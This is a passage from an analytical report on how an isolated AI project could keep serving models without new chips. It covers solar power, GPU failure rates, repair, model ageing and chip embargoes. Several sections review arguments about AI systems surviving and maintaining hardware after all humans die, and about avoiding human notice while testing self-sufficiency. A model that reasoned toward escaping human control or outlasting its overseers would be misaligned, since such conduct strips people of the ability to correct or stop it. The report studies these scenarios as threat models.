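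Power is the only limit in the table that can end all serving within days. Backup generators at datacentres usually have fuel for a few days at most. After that the project needs its own supply, and one replica needs far less power than a training cluster. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a replica running on sixteen of them needs 20 kilowatts. Solar panels produce about a sixth of their rated power averaged over a year, so the replica needs 120 kilowatts of panels, or 300 panels of 400 watts each. To run through a 16-hour night, it also needs 320 kilowatt-hours of batteries, about as much as five electric cars hold. Running all 100,000 chips would take 125 megawatts around the clock and nearly two million panels.

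A small company could build the 300-panel system in a few months, and a determined project could do so before a crisis. The panels would produce less power in winter than these averages, but the project could switch the replica off when the batteries ran low, which would only delay its work.

### Do semiconductors last for decades?

Most arguments about how long AI hardware would last without replacement concern a much harsher case, in which all humans have died and AI systems must look after themselves. The hardware claims can still be tested against the failure data, and some also apply to a project with staff.

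Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that an AI that inherited all existing chips would have no urgent need to make more. Those chips would include millions of GPUs still in warehouses or on their way to customers. As Gwern understands it, working semiconductors have a half-life of several decades, especially if they are not in use. Even a century later, billions of processors might work after minor repairs.

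The failure data are compatible with a half-life of decades but don't establish it. At a constant annual attrition rate $a$, the half-life is $\ln 2/a$, or 139 years at the low estimate of 0.5%, 23 years at the middle estimate and seven years at the high one. Gwern's figure agrees with the middle estimate if chips do not wear out. However, his figure is for semiconductors, and a GPU also needs the small parts around it to work. On Titan, a resistor that cost a fraction of the processors' price corroded and failed before they did.

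A staffed project that owns only its own chips cannot draw on the huge stock, but it could run its chips in batches if they barely age while switched off and sealed in dry storage. If it divided 100,000 chips into five batches of 20,000 and used each batch for five years, it would always have at least about 16,400 working chips over 25 years, because even on the wear-out curve 82% of a batch survives five years. If it ran all 100,000 from the start, it would have almost none left after 13 years.

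Storing chips would let the project serve models for years longer, but it would slow training. With only 20,000 chips running, the example training run would take two years instead of 146 days. There is also little evidence that stored GPUs keep well, since owners rarely store expensive GPUs for a decade.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case from a much smaller starting point. He imagines an AI as capable as a brilliant human, running on one solar-powered chip, with two remotely operated robots to do the physical work. Solar cells can last 30 years, and he says GPUs reportedly last for decades. An AI that could not replace its chips would keep them free of dust and far cooler than their specifications require, and it could scavenge more from houses and datacentres. In the same discussion, Byrnes argues that running a model requires much less from the hardware than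 training one.

That last claim is the best supported, given the earlier figures of 16 chips to serve a trillion-weight model and about 9,600 to train one in a year. Titan's record supports the advice about cooling, and the Natick trial suggests that sealing machines in dry nitrogen may also help, although neither shows how many years an AI chip would gain. "Decades" is longer than any published record for GPUs under heavy load. Relying on a single chip is also risky, even if it is well maintained. At 3% annual attrition, it has a 26% chance of failing within ten years, so Byrnes's AI would need its scavenged spares early on.

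Byrnes also assumes that a very capable model will fit on one chip. The leading models of 2026 need many chips, but smaller models have been catching up quickly. If that continues, running a model of a given ability will take less and less hardware, for a staffed project as much as for an AI on its own.

A critic replied to Byrnes that power would fail long before the chips did. Citing two Reddit comments, the critic expected electricity grids to collapse within days of losing their human operators and generators to break down within weeks or months. The failure data don't cover power stations, but they do rule out chip failures as the cause of such a quick collapse. Even a fleet that loses 10% of its chips a year would lose only about 2% in ten weeks.

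Byrnes pointed out that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not depend on the grid. The critic had missed this, and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. So they disagreed less about hardware than it first appeared. For a project with staff and a working grid, the critic's objection applies only if someone cuts off the electricity.

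### Can AI maintain its hardware without people?

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Just keeping existing models running would take constant repair of the power supply and buildings, and self-sufficiency would also require mining and chipmaking. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

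An isolated project with staff needs only the upkeep part of this, which people can do, because it does not need to grow. Cotra also describes a stage before any building, when the AIs could make their code more efficient or distil themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. She expects them to exhaust these improvements eventually. But a project that only wants to hold its serving capacity steady could use them to offset chip failures for a long time, since at 9% attrition the remaining chips need only make up for the 9% lost each year.

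The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts Cotra's timeline. In their conversation in Asterisk, he gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years. His main reason is that it is hard to build robots that are durable and cheap to repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out cannot replace a human body that works for decades.

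Lee's other reason is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and don't write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems might work out the rest by trial and error.

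The robots don't matter to an isolated project that has its own technicians, but tacit knowledge does. The need for it probably prevents the project from making its own modern chips, at least for many years. Repair seems far easier to learn. The Shenzhen company that can fix 200 chips a month rented out GPUs until 2025, then switched to repairing them without Nvidia's approval. Its staff may have had earlier experience, but the switch still took far less than decades.

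AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself, because people run the power grid and make the replacements for everything that breaks. GPUs last about five to seven years, and the knowledge needed to make them is spread across companies and countries. An AI could learn all these skills, but it would risk its future by relying on them untested, and humans might notice if it tested them.

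The argument is strong on power and manufacturing but weaker on GPU lifetimes. If GPUs last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, 3.6% of them still work after 20 years. Of 100,000 chips, that leaves about 3,600, enough for more than 200 serving replicas. Most chips would fail near the six-year average only if they wore out at similar ages. A commenter also objected that the post overlooks partial solutions an AI in this position would look for. Running chips cooler or in batches would be two examples.

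AI Impacts, like Cotra, Lee, Gwern and Byrnes, considers only AI operating without humans. The central objection doesn't apply to a staffed project, because its technicians are still alive, but the advice to test first is still useful. The project could rehearse isolation by refusing all deliveries and outside repairs for six months while suppliers were still available. It would learn which parts run short and which faults its staff can't fix while there was still time to buy the parts or learn the repairs.

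The two cases are likely to become more alike as machines take over more of the work. Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and would like someone to map who they are and track the number. Most of them presumably make things that an isolated project has already given up, such as new chips. Keeping one finished datacentre running must take far fewer people, but nobody seems to have counted them.

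### What a model is worth if nobody retrains it

A stored model will give answers of the same quality in ten years as it does today, and it will still be able to write software, use tools and read documents that did not exist when its developer trained it. The project can also fine-tune it with little compute. But it will fall behind other developers' models as they keep improving them.

AI models have been improving very fast. METR, an organization that tests them, measures them by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Twenty months later, public models reached up to 27 hours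 on a new and harder set of tasks, while a project that had stopped training in early 2025 would still be at about an hour.

A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by

$$2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$$

in a year. If the trend continued, a model frozen at 27 hours would face rivals at about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later. Losing 9% of one's chips is trivial by comparison.

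The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

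Models may also be improving more slowly at real work than on these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times longer than those Google sees. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a frozen model is less useful today than METR's estimates suggest, but it also loses its value more slowly.

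Rival models will also be getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Estimates vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another.

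An isolated project would miss out on much of this fall in price. OpenAI trained a new model that did the same job as o3 at 1/725 of the price, rather than making o3 itself that much cheaper to run, and the new model may also have run on better chips. Part of the fall may come from lower profit margins, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. New models, new chips, better serving software and lower margins could all have contributed, and their data don't show how much each did.

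The project could make up for dead chips by using better serving software and distilling its models into smaller ones. On a logarithmic scale, the general trend of a 13-fold fall in cost is 28 times as large as a 9% annual loss of chips, so the project would need to achieve only a twenty-eighth of that trend to keep its output level. But it would be serving the same number of users while everybody else served many more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates from chip sales that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If the project's own capacity stayed flat, its share would fall by 62% on the first measure and 78% on the second.

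How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A project that uses its model to maintain its own software or sort through its own archives gets as much work from it as before. But a project that sells access to its model could lose customers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU in 2025 were at most a year behind the frontier, so within about a year customers could run something comparable at home. Computer security may be the worst case, because an old model would have to defend the project against attackers who use new ones.

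The project can also replace its ageing model with a better one that another developer has trained and released. Even if it can't get new chips, it can do this as long as it can receive a terabyte of data by any route. The newer model might need more memory or run poorly on old chips, and developers could stop releasing weights. But the project would face the full ageing problem only if it lost access to other developers' models as well as to chips.

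An isolated project running models frozen in 2026 would still need its staff to do a lot of the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The project could use such models as very productive assistants, but it should not count on them to run the datacentre.

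### What withholding chips achieves

A supplier or government that withholds chips can slow a project's next model within months, mostly by denying the project its planned growth in computing capacity rather than through hardware failures. In the first year at 9% attrition, the 146-day training run takes about 13 days longer. If the next run needed 2.6 times as much computing, in line with a year of growth in capacity, and the project got no new chips, the run would take about 380 days even without any failures. That is nearly eight months longer than planned.

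The Chinese developer DeepSeek had a delay of this kind, although the cause was the quality of the chips it could get, not attrition. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they could not complete a successful run and had more success using the chips for inference. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* says that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for inference, and that the training problems were the main reason the launch slipped from May 2025. DeepSeek lost ground to rivals in the meantime.

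An embargo on chips does very little to stop a project from running the models it already has. If a government wants to stop a developer from using a dangerous model, an embargo could take a decade or more to work, and by then the developer might have copied the weights elsewhere. Cutting the power works within days if the project has no supply of its own, but it requires control over the site or the grid, which foreign governments seldom have. Withholding spare parts makes the hardware decline faster than a chip embargo does, but not soon enough to be useful in a negotiation.

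The threat to withhold chips is therefore about the future, and its force depends on how much the project cares about keeping up. A company that lives by selling the best model could be in trouble within a year, but a military project satisfied with its current model can wait, losing perhaps a few percent of its chips each year. Much of the pressure comes from rivals' progress, so if rivals agreed to pause their own training, the isolated project would fall behind more slowly and have less reason to make concessions.

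A project that expects an embargo can also reduce its effect by stockpiling chips and parts. It might also rush its next training run while its cluster is still large and in good repair. That would undermine a government's attempt to slow the project down, and the result would be worse if the project cut back on safety testing to save time.

Smugglers can also get chips past an embargo. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, as many as the example project started with. At 9% attrition, the project would need about 9,000 chips a year, worth $270 million, to replace its losses. Smuggling in that many would keep its fleet from shrinking, though it would still fall behind developers who can buy as many chips as they like.
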